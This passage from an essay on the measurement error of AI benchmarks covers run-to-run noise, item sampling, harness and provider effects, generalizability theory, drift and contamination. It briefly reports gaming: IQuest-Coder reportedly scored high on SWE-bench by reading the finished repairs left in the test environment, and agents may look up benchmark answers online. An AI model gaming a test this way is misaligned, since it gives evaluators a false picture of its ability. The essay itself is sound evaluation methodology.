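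With resource limits up to about three times the specified level, fewer attempts crashed, but the score did not change significantly because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, agents began to succeed with methods that need a lot of memory, so the test became easier. Repeatability requires unchanged conditions, so a deliberate change in memory does not measure it. But under a tight limit, a brief spike in memory use can crash one attempt and not the next on the same machine, which is run-to-run noise. Anthropic also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, though it has not measured this effect.

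Terminal-Bench's maintainers applied Anthropic's method to version 4.0 in August 2026. They ran the tasks with generous resources, chose settings that would not affect the results, and allowed eight hours per task. Agents now time out less often.

### Two sources of error in one score

If the evaluator cares about generalised accuracy, meaning performance on all similar items, the uncertainty in a score comes from the choice of items as well as the scatter between runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula that combines the two.

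Suppose the model has a probability pᵢ of solving item i on any one run. Over K independent runs, its average score on that item has an expected value of pᵢ and a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. Now suppose that the n items are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, so that p varies from item to item. The variance of an item's average score is the variance of its expected value plus the average of its variance, or Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))/K, where E means the average over the pool. Taking the mean of n independent items divides this by n:

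variance of the score = (1/n)[Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))/K]

The first term is the item-sampling error and the second is the run-to-run noise. Running the test more times reduces only the run-to-run noise, while adding more items reduces both.

If a model always solves 70% of the items on a 500-item benchmark, never solves 10% and solves the other 20% half the time, its expected score is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.80, or 80%. Only the items it solves half the time contribute run-to-run noise. Each has p(1 − p) = 0.25, where p is the probability that the model solves the item, so E(p(1 − p)) across the benchmark is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. The average of p² is 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.75, so Var(p) is 0.75 − 0.80² = 0.11.

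With one run, the standard deviation from run-to-run noise is √(0.05/500), or 1.0 percentage point, and the standard deviation from the choice of items is √(0.11/500), or 1.5 points. The variances add, so the total standard deviation is √(0.16/500), or 1.8 points. Averaging ten runs cuts the run-to-run part from 1.0 point to 0.3 but lowers the total only to 1.5, and no number of further runs would lower it much more.

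*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a paper on testing small coding agents, describes a case in which the two kinds of error led to different verdicts. A new version of an agent succeeded in 21 more runs than the old version on 128 tasks, a gain of 4.10 points. This was 2.9 standard deviations of run-to-run noise, so the new version was very probably better on those tasks. But the tasks came from only 19 software repositories. When the team treated the repositories as a sample from a larger pool, the one-sided p-value was 0.0405, above the limit of 0.025 they had set, so the gain did not count as evidence that the new version would be better on other repositories. These figures imply a standard error of about 1.4 points in the first analysis and about 2.3 in the second.

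That team resampled whole repositories because tasks from the same repository tend to be alike, so 128 tasks provide less information than 128 independent tasks would. Miller found the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one of these tests, DROP, the correct standard error was about three times what the simple formula gave.

The idea of a pool is also a simplification, because hardly any benchmark is a random sample from a defined set of items. Developers usually collect the questions they can find, or write questions until they have enough, and the formula can't account for a systematic difference between those questions and the ones the evaluator cares about.

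### What more runs can buy

Repeating a test does not reduce the item-sampling error, so it can narrow the error bar only so far. In the 500-item example, unlimited runs would narrow it by 17%. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit for real models. It used the 100 most recent free problems on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, except one for which some requests got no response. Sixteen models attempted each of the remaining 99 problems five times with each of two prompts, mostly at a temperature of 0.3, and the website's own judge marked all 15,840 attempts.

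Unlimited repetition would narrow the error bar by at most 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On average, a model got the same result, pass or fail, all five times on 80% of the problems, so repetition had little noise to average out. Zhou and colleagues warn that a higher temperature, or more problems of middling difficulty, would raise these limits. Some of the noise they found may have come from the judge, which rejects programs that run too slowly and may measure different times for the same program.

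Repeated runs can also make an error bar less accurate if the evaluator analyses them wrongly. GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% on 99 problems with five runs each. The correct error bar is about 9 points either way for its performance on similar problems, and about 2 points for its performance on these 99 problems alone. Treating the runs as 495 independent results gives about 4 points, which is roughly half the correct figure for similar problems and twice the correct figure for these 99.

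With the correct error bars, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to separate. A model's plausible positions typically covered two to four of the sixteen places, so the data could still distinguish the top of the table from the bottom, but not first place from second.

If money is limited, the best number of runs per item depends on the cost of a new item compared with the cost of a run. Zhou and colleagues derive it as

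K = √[(E(p(1 − p))/Var(p)) × (cost of an item/cost of a run)]

In the 500-item example, the first ratio is 0.05/0.11, or 0.45. If writing and checking a new item costs as much as 100 runs, the best choice is about seven runs per item. If new items cost nothing to write and check, it is best to run each item once and spend the whole budget on more items. The exact number of runs matters little because precision changes slowly near the optimum. The main reason given for recommending two or three runs is that one can't tell from a single run how much of the uncertainty is run-to-run noise.

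Two or three runs give only a rough idea of how much a score varies between runs. *DecoyCount* (2026), a study of how well models count objects in pictures, ran every combination of model and prompt three times and found that the spread varied thirteenfold, from 0.19% for GPT-6 Astra on one type of prompt to 2.47% for Kimi K3 on another. Much of that range could be chance, because 18 equally noisy combinations with three runs each would typically show a ratio of about nine between the largest and smallest spread. The study sensibly pooled all 18 into one standard deviation of 0.70%, although this will be too small for any model that really is noisier than the rest.

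Some studies repeat their tests even less. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) ran every baseline agent three times, but ran 15 of the 24 combinations of an agent and a proposed improvement only once. The researchers judged those 15 using the variation between baseline runs, which assumes that an improved agent's results vary about as much as the original's. They checked that assumption by repeating the other nine combinations.

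### The smallest difference a benchmark can show

The same calculation gives the resolution of a benchmark, which is the smallest difference between two models that it can reliably detect. Suppose two models each have a total spread of 1.8 points on 500 items, and the evaluator treats their scores as independent. The difference between their scores then has a standard deviation of 1.8 × √2, or 2.5 points, and multiplying by 1.96 for 95% confidence gives a threshold of about 5 points. A 3-point lead would be weak evidence that one model was better at such tasks in general.

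Both models usually attempt the same items, though, and a hard item tends to be hard for both. If the sample happens to contain many hard items, both scores fall and the difference between them changes less. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, in which the evaluator subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item and calculates the standard error from those differences. The variance of the difference becomes

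(1/n)[Var(p_A) + Var(p_B) − 2Cov(p_A, p_B) + E(p_A(1 − p_A))/K + E(p_B(1 − p_B))/K]

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two models find the same items hard. The table gives the resulting 95% thresholds for two models that both have the mix of items in the example. The correlation is between the two models' chances of solving each item.

| Comparison on 500 items | One run each | Ten runs each |
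|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 5.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Paired, correlation 0.5 | 4.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Paired, correlation 0.8 | 3.3 points | 2.0 points |
| On these 500 items only | 2.8 points | 0.9 points |

Repetition helps more in a paired comparison than for a single score. Pairing removes much of the item-sampling error, so run-to-run noise makes up a larger share of the remaining error. With a correlation of 0.8, ten runs lower the threshold by nearly 40%. The limits of 14% and 23% that Zhou and colleagues found apply to one model's score, so someone comparing two similar models may have good reason to run them more often than those figures suggest.

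The bottom row does not account for the choice of items. Its one-run figure of 2.8 points is the ISO repeatability limit, 2.8σ, when σ is 1.0 point. *DecoyCount* uses the same rule without naming it. It multiplies its pooled standard deviation by 1.96√2 to get a minimum gap of 1.93%, and calls any smaller difference flat.

These thresholds control false alarms, but they don't ensure that the benchmark detects a real difference. If one model is truly 5 points better and the threshold is 5 points, the measured gap will fall below the threshold about half the time. To detect a difference in 80% of attempts, the evaluator has to multiply the standard deviation by 2.8 instead of 1.96, which raises the unpaired figure from 5 points to 7. Miller calls this larger figure the minimum detectable effect. In his example of a 198-question benchmark with many questions of middling difficulty, it is 13.2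 points with one run per model and 7.5 with ten. He also calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes about 1,000 questions under fairly favourable assumptions.

In a similar calculation for coding agents, Bjarnason and colleagues found that if scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, an evaluator needs 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. The calculation includes only run-to-run noise, so it can establish an improvement on the benchmark's 500 tasks but not on other software.

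Very small tests have poor resolution. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that the software company EPAM built to test models on its own kinds of work, including translating code from one database system to another. Two identical runs on 20 cases differed in accuracy by 5.6 points, or about one case, since each case is worth 5 points. With the same mix of items as in the 500-item example, the difference between two 20-item runs would have a standard deviation of 7 points, so it would exceed 5.6 points quite often. In another comparison, an apparent effect changed direction when the researchers repeated it.

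One rule of thumb is to accept a difference between two versions of a system only if it exceeds the sum of their score ranges (highest minus lowest) plus a margin. The rule is easy to apply and very cautious. With five normally distributed scores per version, the two ranges add up to about 4.7 standard deviations on average, whereas a difference of 1.2 standard deviations between the means would be significant at the 95% level. The rule also becomes stricter with more runs, because the ranges tend to widen while the error in the means shrinks.

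The 95% thresholds assume that repeated scores follow a roughly normal distribution. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, 11 of 12 sets of ten scores passed a test for normality, although ten scores are too few to reveal anything but a large departure. Atil and colleagues concluded from two sets of 20 scores that their scores were not normally distributed, with a p-value below one in a billion. Their test can't produce such a small p-value from 20 scores if it compares them with a normal curve with the same mean and spread, so they probably used the wrong curve. The p-value is not evidence that their scores were lopsided, though they may have been.

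None of these formulas accounts for selection. If a developer tries several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is probably due partly to luck. *Contain, Conform, Compare* estimates that when five equally good variants are compared with a baseline, the top variant will be ahead by an average of 2.4 points through chance alone. Running the winner again removes the part of this lead that came from run-to-run noise, but removing the rest requires new test items.

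### Where this differs from noise in a sensor

The pressure sensor's noise comes mainly from its electronics and is about the same at 30 kPa as at 50 kPa. A benchmark's noise depends heavily on the item. An item that the model always solves adds no noise, and one it solves half the time adds the most. In one of its two scaffolds, DeepSWE solved an average of 34.4% of the SWE-bench tasks per run. It solved 52.9% at least once in five attempts but 15.5% in all five, so for more than a third of the tasks the outcome of a single attempt was partly luck.

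A model's total score can stay steady even when many of its answers change between runs. In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered a general-knowledge test ten times at a temperature of 1.0. It gave the same answer in at least nine runs on only half the questions, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of just 0.3 points because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

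The cancellation works only if the errors are independent. Another model in the same experiment, Mixtral, answered 99% of the questions consistently by the same standard, but its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.3 points. One bad run would explain both figures. If a fault had lowered one score by about 29 points without affecting the other nine, most questions would still have had nine matching answers. The variance formula does not account for a fault that affects a whole run, so an evaluator should look at the individual scores as well as their standard deviation.

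The noise also shrinks as the score approaches 0% or 100%. On 500 items, run-to-run noise can't exceed 2.2 points for a model that averages 50%, or 0.6 points for one that averages 98%. At 98%, the model always solves almost all the items, and those items add no noise but also can't register any improvement. Better repeatability near the top of the scale therefore doesn't mean that the benchmark measures ability more precisely there.

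The most important difference is that an evaluator can eliminate this noise without making the score more accurate. Suppose she sets the temperature to zero in the 500-item example and uses kernels that always add in the same order. Each of the 100 half-the-time items now has the same outcome in every run. If half of them are right and half wrong, the score is still 80%, and the run-to-run spread falls from 1.0 point to zero. But p is now either 0 or 1 for every item, so Var(p) rises from 0.11 to 0.16. The total spread is still 1.8 points, as it was for a single run before, but averaging more runs can't reduce it. At the original temperature, averaging ten runs would have reduced it to 1.5 points.

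Miller warns against lowering a model's temperature to make its scores more repeatable. In one of his examples, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chances of being right on each question are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above a half becomes 1 and every chance below a half becomes 0. This triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. If the chances instead run from one third to 1, the average score also rises from 67% to 75%, although the model's weights are the same.

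A model's score can change substantially with the sampling temperature. In the simpler of the two scaffolds, DeepSWE solved 31.4% of the SWE-bench tasks at a temperature of 1.0 but only 20.4% at zero. Devstral 2, a larger model, scored about 64% at both temperatures tested. Temperature therefore helps define what the benchmark measures, and an evaluator who lowers it to get more consistent scores may end up measuring something else.

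When the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the evaluator can remove run-to-run noise by using the probability the model gives to the correct letter as the score for the item. This has the same effect as averaging an unlimited number of runs, and Miller recommends it where possible. It doesn't work for a model that reasons before it answers, because the probability of the final letter depends on the preceding reasoning. For most current models, the evaluator therefore has to repeat the runs and average the scores.

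Exact repeatability is still useful for finding faults. Hydari and Iqbal suggest using fixed seeds and a temperature of zero to check whether a change in an agent's behaviour came from the prompt, the tools or a new version of the model. The engineer needs two runs to be identical until something changes, whether or not their score is typical of the model.

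## How much does a score depend on who runs the test, how and when?

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, when run through one harness and 70.3% when run through another (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). Identical runs of a benchmark usually differ by a point or two, which is too little to explain a gap of about 30 points.

Engineers would treat differences in score between testers, methods or dates as a matter of reproducibility, because part of the measuring system has changed. An influence quantity should affect the score without changing the quantity being measured. Possible influence quantities include the wording of the prompt, the rule for extracting the answer, the tools, the number of tokens the model may write and the company whose servers run it, but not all of them meet that condition. A faulty extraction rule does, since it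 marks a right answer wrong after the model has finished. Giving the model a calculator changes what it can do, so the evaluator may be measuring something else.

### Choices that a published score leaves out

GPQA-Diamond is one of the simplest benchmarks, with 198 science questions and four options for each. But *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, reports that four popular programs all ran it differently. One prompts the model to think step by step and sets the temperature to 0. Another uses a temperature of 0.5 and requires the last line of the response to follow a fixed format. A third uses a temperature of 1.0 and doesn't prompt the model to reason.

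Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept to one implementation. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* repeated the range without this caveat. AI companies' own GPQA-Diamond scores match those from independent runs. There is therefore little evidence that the prompt matters much for current reasoning models on simple question sets.

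Agent scores are more sensitive to the test setup. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The interface used to call the model can matter too. OpenAI reports scores up to 3 points higher on SWE-bench Verified with its newer interface than its older one, and the Chinese company MiniMax reports a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents.

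The largest gaps came from the provider, the company that hosts the model. Anyone may run an open-weight model, and Epoch AI sent the same questions to many companies that do. In one of its charts, described by The Decoder, GLM-4.6 scores around 80% on GPQA-Diamond through some providers and below 40% through others. Much of this gap is unrelated to the model's ability to answer science questions, because some providers rejected requests when they were busy, and Epoch AI counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after several attempts. It did this to compare providers, and it normally clears such errors before publishing a score.

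Other faults are harder to spot. Some providers cut replies off before the advertised limit. The larger gpt-oss model needs more than 32,000 tokens to score as well as it can on GPQA-Diamond, and several providers allow fewer. One provider never received the setting for reasoning effort, so low, medium and high all gave the same result. An evaluator who looked only at the scores could have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help.

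Disclosure makes such problems easier to find. Epoch AI publishes the full record of most runs and states that it uses each model's default temperature and leaves the general instructions empty. It also states that it reaches OpenAI's models through the older interface, so a reader can at least suspect that they might do somewhat better through the newer one.

### Twenty-six ways to ask the same questions

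*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) reports the broadest recent test of harness effects on multiple-choice questions. Twelve open-weight models answered the same 3,679 questions from four benchmarks in 26 configurations, all at a temperature of zero. In 24 of the configurations, which combined four prompt formats with six orders of the options, the model wrote an answer and the harness extracted the chosen option from it. The other two used likelihood scoring, the default in some widely used software. In this method the model writes nothing, and the harness selects the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability, adjusted for length.

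In Parupudi's test of twelve models, the top model, gemma4-31b, scored between 31% and 89% depending on the configuration. Four models came first in at least one configuration, including mixtral-8x7b, which placed eleventh in Parupudi's reference configuration. Parupudi concludes that the choice of harness determines which model ranks first.

Four models each came first in at least one configuration, but two of them won 24 of the 26, with median leads of about 5 and 3 points. The other two won one configuration each, by 1 and 3 questions out of 3,679, margins small enough to count as ties. Mixtral never scored above 66%, so it can only have won where every stronger model did unusually badly, probably under likelihood scoring. Guessing would get 25% of the questions right, so a score of 31% from a model that usually gets 88% suggests that the method is failing to measure what the model knows.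 Parupudi calls all 26 configurations equally defensible because each appears in published work, but an evaluator who saw both scores would almost certainly prefer one method to the other.

Parupudi calls a question "robust" for a model if the model gets it right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26, and "fragile" otherwise. Fragile questions accounted for an average of 95.7% of the gap between models next to each other in the ranking. On the questions that were robust for both models, the two models had identical results in five of the eleven neighbouring pairs and differed on just one question in four more.

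Nearly all the questions are fragile, so this doesn't mean that the rankings rest on an unreliable minority of them. The four pairs that differed on one question shared only 75 to 158 robust questions, or 2% to 4% of the total. If a gap were spread evenly over the whole benchmark, 96% to 98% of it would come from the remaining questions, which is roughly what Parupudi found. Few questions could have counted as robust, because a model can't be right in all 26 configurations more often than it is right in its worst one. For gemma4-31b, whose worst score was 31%, at most 31% of the questions could be robust.

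The separate figures for each kind of change are more informative. Evaluators often fix the order of the options and treat the scoring method as a technicality, but these figures suggest that the scoring method matters more.

The twelve models averaged 75% in the reference configuration. The average falls to 60% if a question counts only when the model gets it right in all six option orders. The same requirement lowers it to 40% across prompt formats and to 31% across the two scoring methods. Parupudi also found that the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones are fragile for 96% of models, against 85% for the other questions. Shortening a benchmark to its most informative questions will therefore tend to make it more sensitive to the harness.

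Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. Each question appeared in 24 versions, with changes such as paraphrased wording, different worked examples and random added text. A model's performance on a dataset explained 92.4% of the variation in how consistently it answered. On film reviews, where every model scored 95% to 97%, the models gave the same answer to all 24 versions of 81% to 94% of the questions.

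This is well above the reported chance figure, but that figure treats every item as equally difficult. A model that always gets the easy 95% right and always misses the other 5% would be perfectly consistent without being especially robust. There were also exceptions to the general pattern, such as two sizes of gpt-oss that scored within a point of each other on a reading test but were consistent on 78% and 56% of the items. Still, the pattern fits Epoch AI's experience with GPQA-Diamond. Small changes of wording matter less as models master a task, but a change of scoring method can sharply lower even the strongest model's score.

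### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

In ARC-AGI-3, the model plays turn-based games without being told the rules or the goal, and its score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) traced part of the company's poor results to how the official harness handled memory. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the thinking behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

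OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next and, instead of deleting old messages, summarised the earlier history, a method called compaction. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also wrote a sixth as many tokens, because it no longer had to work out the game afresh each turn.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, defended its harness at the time as a fair way to compare companies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September it was reporting scores from two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter harness tests how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra,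 scored at best 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

Both scores are useful. The Standard harness helps someone who wants to compare models alone, because it stops a company from gaining an advantage through its software. The adapter is closer to how customers use the model, and arguably closer to the human test, since a person playing the game remembers why she made her last move. Most of the improvement since OpenAI's experiment must have come from the model, because GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same memory features in that experiment and still scored only 38.3%. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, therefore goes too far.

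### Splitting the variation into parts

When several things affect a score, an evaluator needs to know which are worth controlling. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for tests of people, is a method for finding this out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies it to language models.

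The evaluator begins with a pilot, called a G-study, in which several models answer every item with every prompt more than once. Differences between repeats with the same model, item and prompt are run-to-run noise. If one prompt gives higher scores than another across all items and models, the difference is due to the prompt. If prompt A does better on some items and prompt B on others, there is an interaction between item and prompt. If a prompt helps some models more than others, there is an interaction between model and prompt. A statistical program estimates the variance due to each source.

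The next step, called a D-study, uses those variances to predict the error of a test that nobody has run yet. For one model at one temperature, with N items, V prompts and R runs of each combination, a simplified version of Messing's formula is

variance of the score = σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(item × prompt)/(NV) + σ²(run)/(NVR)

The second term shrinks only if the evaluator uses more prompts, however many items or runs she adds.

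Suppose a pilot of the earlier example, a model that averages 80% on 500 items, gave variances of 0.09 for items, 0.02 for the interaction and 0.05 for runs. Suppose also that average scores differ between prompts with a standard deviation of 2 points (a variance of 0.0004). The table compares three ways to spend ten times the original budget.

| Design | Attempts | Standard deviation of the score |
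|---|---|---|
| 500 items, 1 prompt, 1 run | 500 | 2.7 points |
| 500 items, 1 prompt, 10 runs | 5,000 | 2.5 points |
| 5,000 items, 1 prompt, 1 run | 5,000 | 2.1 points |
| 500 items, 10 prompts, 1 run each | 5,000 | 1.5 points |

In the third row, with 5,000 items, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.6 points because it counts only the error from the items. The true figure is 2.1. Adding items narrows the error bar but doesn't reduce the error from the prompt, so the error bar becomes more misleading as the test grows, which is the problem in Messing's title. In Messing's two applications, to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

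Real pilot data don't always support using more prompts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. All the prompt terms together made up 2.7% of the variance, while differences between questions made up about 80%. The plan recommended by the D-study therefore added questions first, and added prompts only after using all 200 available questions. With the extra prompts, its error was about half that of a plan that used one prompt throughout. That advantage depends on how many questions are available, and MMLU has thousands more. A third plan, which ran each question three times with one prompt, had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the recommended plan.

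In a safety benchmark where judge models marked the replies, the choice of judge affected scores the most. The D-study predicted that moving from one prompt and one judge to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many ratings. Using five prompts, three judges and eight runs would require 120 times as many ratings as the original design and cut the error by only about 5% more.

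The accuracy of these predictions depends on the pilot. With four prompts, the true standard deviation between prompts could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate, even if the prompts are a random sample from a normal distribution. The method also assumes that every prompt measures the same thing. Messing counts different agent harnesses as different prompts, but requires the task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method to stay the same. Under that rule, it would make little sense to average the results from the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses or from Parupudi's two scoring methods, so the evaluator has to report them separately.

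### Why one correction cannot serve every model

A technician can measure temperature's effect on a pressure sensor once and then correct later readings from any tank. A harness's effect on scores could be corrected the same way if there were no interaction between model and harness, meaning that the harness raised or lowered every model's score by the same amount.

Changing the harness on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't shift every score by the same amount. According to Faisal, Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 49.8% to 97.5% with a provider adapter, a gain of 47.7 points. Adding that gain to GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score would give 118%. The 100% ceiling explains part of the discrepancy, since GPT-6.2 Astra had only 29.7 points left to gain. But the effect also varies for a single model. When ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, the gap between the two harnesses was 36 points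 at the highest level and 81 at the second lowest.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, producing 60,112 scored replies. Two of the scaffolds lowered the average score by 0.8 points each, and the third, map-reduce, lowered it by 7.3. On the sycophancy items, however, map-reduce lowered the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. A ceiling on scores cannot explain these opposite shifts, and a correction based on either model would move the other further from its direct score.

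The cause seems to be that map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options. It splits a question into parts, gives them to several copies of the model and combines their answers. Without the options, the copies were answering an open question. In a separate experiment, Gringras compared the two formats on otherwise identical items. Open answers scored 19.6 points higher than multiple choice on sycophancy and 9.2 points lower on MMLU. The harness extracted the multiple-choice answers by rule, while a judge model marked the open ones, so these gaps reflect differences in both format and marking.

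Gringras also reports that the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the benchmark. These are shares of the variance of single right-or-wrong results, and most of that variance comes from the items. Here, 0.5% corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 3 points among the four average effects (0, −0.8, −0.8 and −7.3 points), which can be a difference of several places on a leaderboard.

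Gringras then estimates a generalizability coefficient, G, to assess whether one combined safety score could rank the models. G is the share of the variation in observed scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. Combined scores from two equally good sets of benchmarks would have a correlation of about G. The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879.

The interval runs from 0, where the ranking would be pure noise, to 0.879, where it would be quite dependable, and six models are too few to tell which is closer to the truth. Gringras is right that the result doesn't support using a combined score to decide whether to release a model, but 0.251 doesn't prove that such scores are unreliable either. Opus and Llama 4 moved in opposite directions, which is much better evidence that evaluators need to test each model in the set-up they plan to use.

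Running every model through one harness treats them all the same, but it cancels only the part of the harness's effect that all models share. The harness may still suit one model better than another. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 harness, Astra leads Gemini by 20.5 points, while with the adapters it leads by 2.5. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads both on the standard harness with 81.2%.

### The same name at a later date

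Drift in a benchmark is hard to establish with a hosted model, because the model has to stay the same between tests and the company can replace its weights without changing its name. In an early example from 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. The model itself had changed, so the drop was not drift in the benchmark.

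The software that serves the model can also change while the weights stay the same. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that three separate faults in its serving systems had made some of Claude's replies worse during the previous weeks. Epoch AI finds that providers serve newly released open-weight models noticeably worse than established ones, and that they fix the bugs over time. A score from the first week, when independent testers most want to publish, may therefore be too low. These changes are instrument drift if the evaluator wants to measure the weights, but real changes in the object if she wants to measure the service that customers receive.

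The two kinds of change look the same from the outside. Epoch AI notes that testing for such faults requires a correct copy of the model on the evaluator's own machine, some knowledge of the provider's software, and control over settings such as the seed, which many providers don't offer. Nobody outside the company has a copy of a closed model. An evaluator can still rule out her own equipment as the cause by regularly rerunning an open-weight model from a stored file on her own computer. If that model's score changes too, the harness or the items have probably changed.

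Benchmarks also change, sometimes for good reason. Epoch AI gives error rates of 43% for the first three tiers of the original version of FrontierMath, its set of very hard math problems, and 40% for the fourth. When it combines results from many benchmarks, it rescales the old scores so that the highest possible score becomes 100%. Since 57% of the problems in the first three tiers were sound, an old score of 40% on them becomes 70%. This assumes that no model ever got credit for a faulty problem. If a model has also taken the revised version, Epoch AI uses only the new score. Someone comparing an uncorrected 40% with a later 70% might see a large gain in ability when the whole difference came from correcting the benchmark.

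### Leaked items

Contamination means benchmark items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. The model may then reproduce the answer to a question it could not otherwise solve. When it does, the score is still correct as benchmark accuracy but too high as an estimate of generalised accuracy.

A leaked benchmark is much more like a leaked school exam than a worn sensor. The exam remains a good test for any pupil who hasn't seen it, and the benchmark works as well as ever for a model trained before the items were published. A sensor with a worn diaphragm misreads whatever the technician connects to it. Training on leaked items changes the model being measured, and the effect varies with each model's exposure, so recalibrating the benchmark can't correct for it.

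It is hard to measure how much leakage raises scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged the 13.8% whose search results contained much of the question's wording and the correct answer. This shows that the questions were available, but not that any model learned from them. The paper estimates that contamination adds about 4 points, but it calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the share flagged and by 0.4, rather than by comparing scores.

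They also had GPT-4o reword 100 questions and gave both versions to six models. When the new wording described the subject of the question indirectly, average accuracy fell by 7.0 points in one of their tables and 11.5 in another. Memorisation would cause a fall, but an indirect description may simply be harder to understand. In a third experiment, models correctly filled in a word missing from a question about half the time. The study compares this with random guessing from the whole vocabulary, which is too lenient because language models predict missing words well from context, even in text they have never seen. Leakage is plausible given these results, but they don't establish how much there was.

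Keeping items secret is a better approach. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports top scores only on private or semi-private task sets. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* describes a way to detect leakage by publishing some items and holding back the rest. If the two sets are equally difficult, a model that does better on the public items may have seen them. In the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% in the official results, a gap that could come from leakage or from easier public games.

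Agents can also find answers during the test. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because the testers' set-up included each project's later history, and the model read the finished repairs there. Deleting that history prevents this. Web access is harder to deal with, because an agent may find a copy of the benchmark online even if its training data contained none. Evaluators can block known sites, but they have to keep the list up to date. They can also turn off web access, but then they are no longer testing the agent that people use.

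## Over what range of ability can a benchmark tell models apart?

A pressure sensor's data sheet gives the range over which its readings stay within a stated uncertainty. To find the equivalent range for a benchmark, an evaluator has to work out how an error in the score translates into an error in the estimate of the model's ability. Psychologists do this for tests of people with item response theory, which treats ability as a number that can't be observed directly and gives each test item a curve relating ability to the chance of a right answer.

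### From score to ability

The usual curve is S-shaped. For a model of ability θ, the chance of getting an item right is

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty, a sets how steeply the curve rises, and c is the chance of guessing right, such as 0.25 for a question with four options. Models far below the item's difficulty succeed only as often as guessing allows, and models far above it almost always succeed. The item separates only the models in between.

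Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, all with a difficulty of 0, a slope a of 1 and no chance of guessing. A model with an ability of 0 then has a 50% chance on each item, and the standard error of its score is √(P(1 − P)/100), or 5 points. To convert this into an error in ability, we divide by the steepness of the curve at that point, which for these items is P(1 − P). The result is

error in ability = 1/√(100 × P(1 − P))

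| Expected score | Ability | Error in the score | Points gained per unit of ability | Error in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5.0 points | 25 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 4.0 points | 16 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 2.9 | 2.2 points | 4.8 | 0.46 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 1.0 point | 1.0 | 1.0 |

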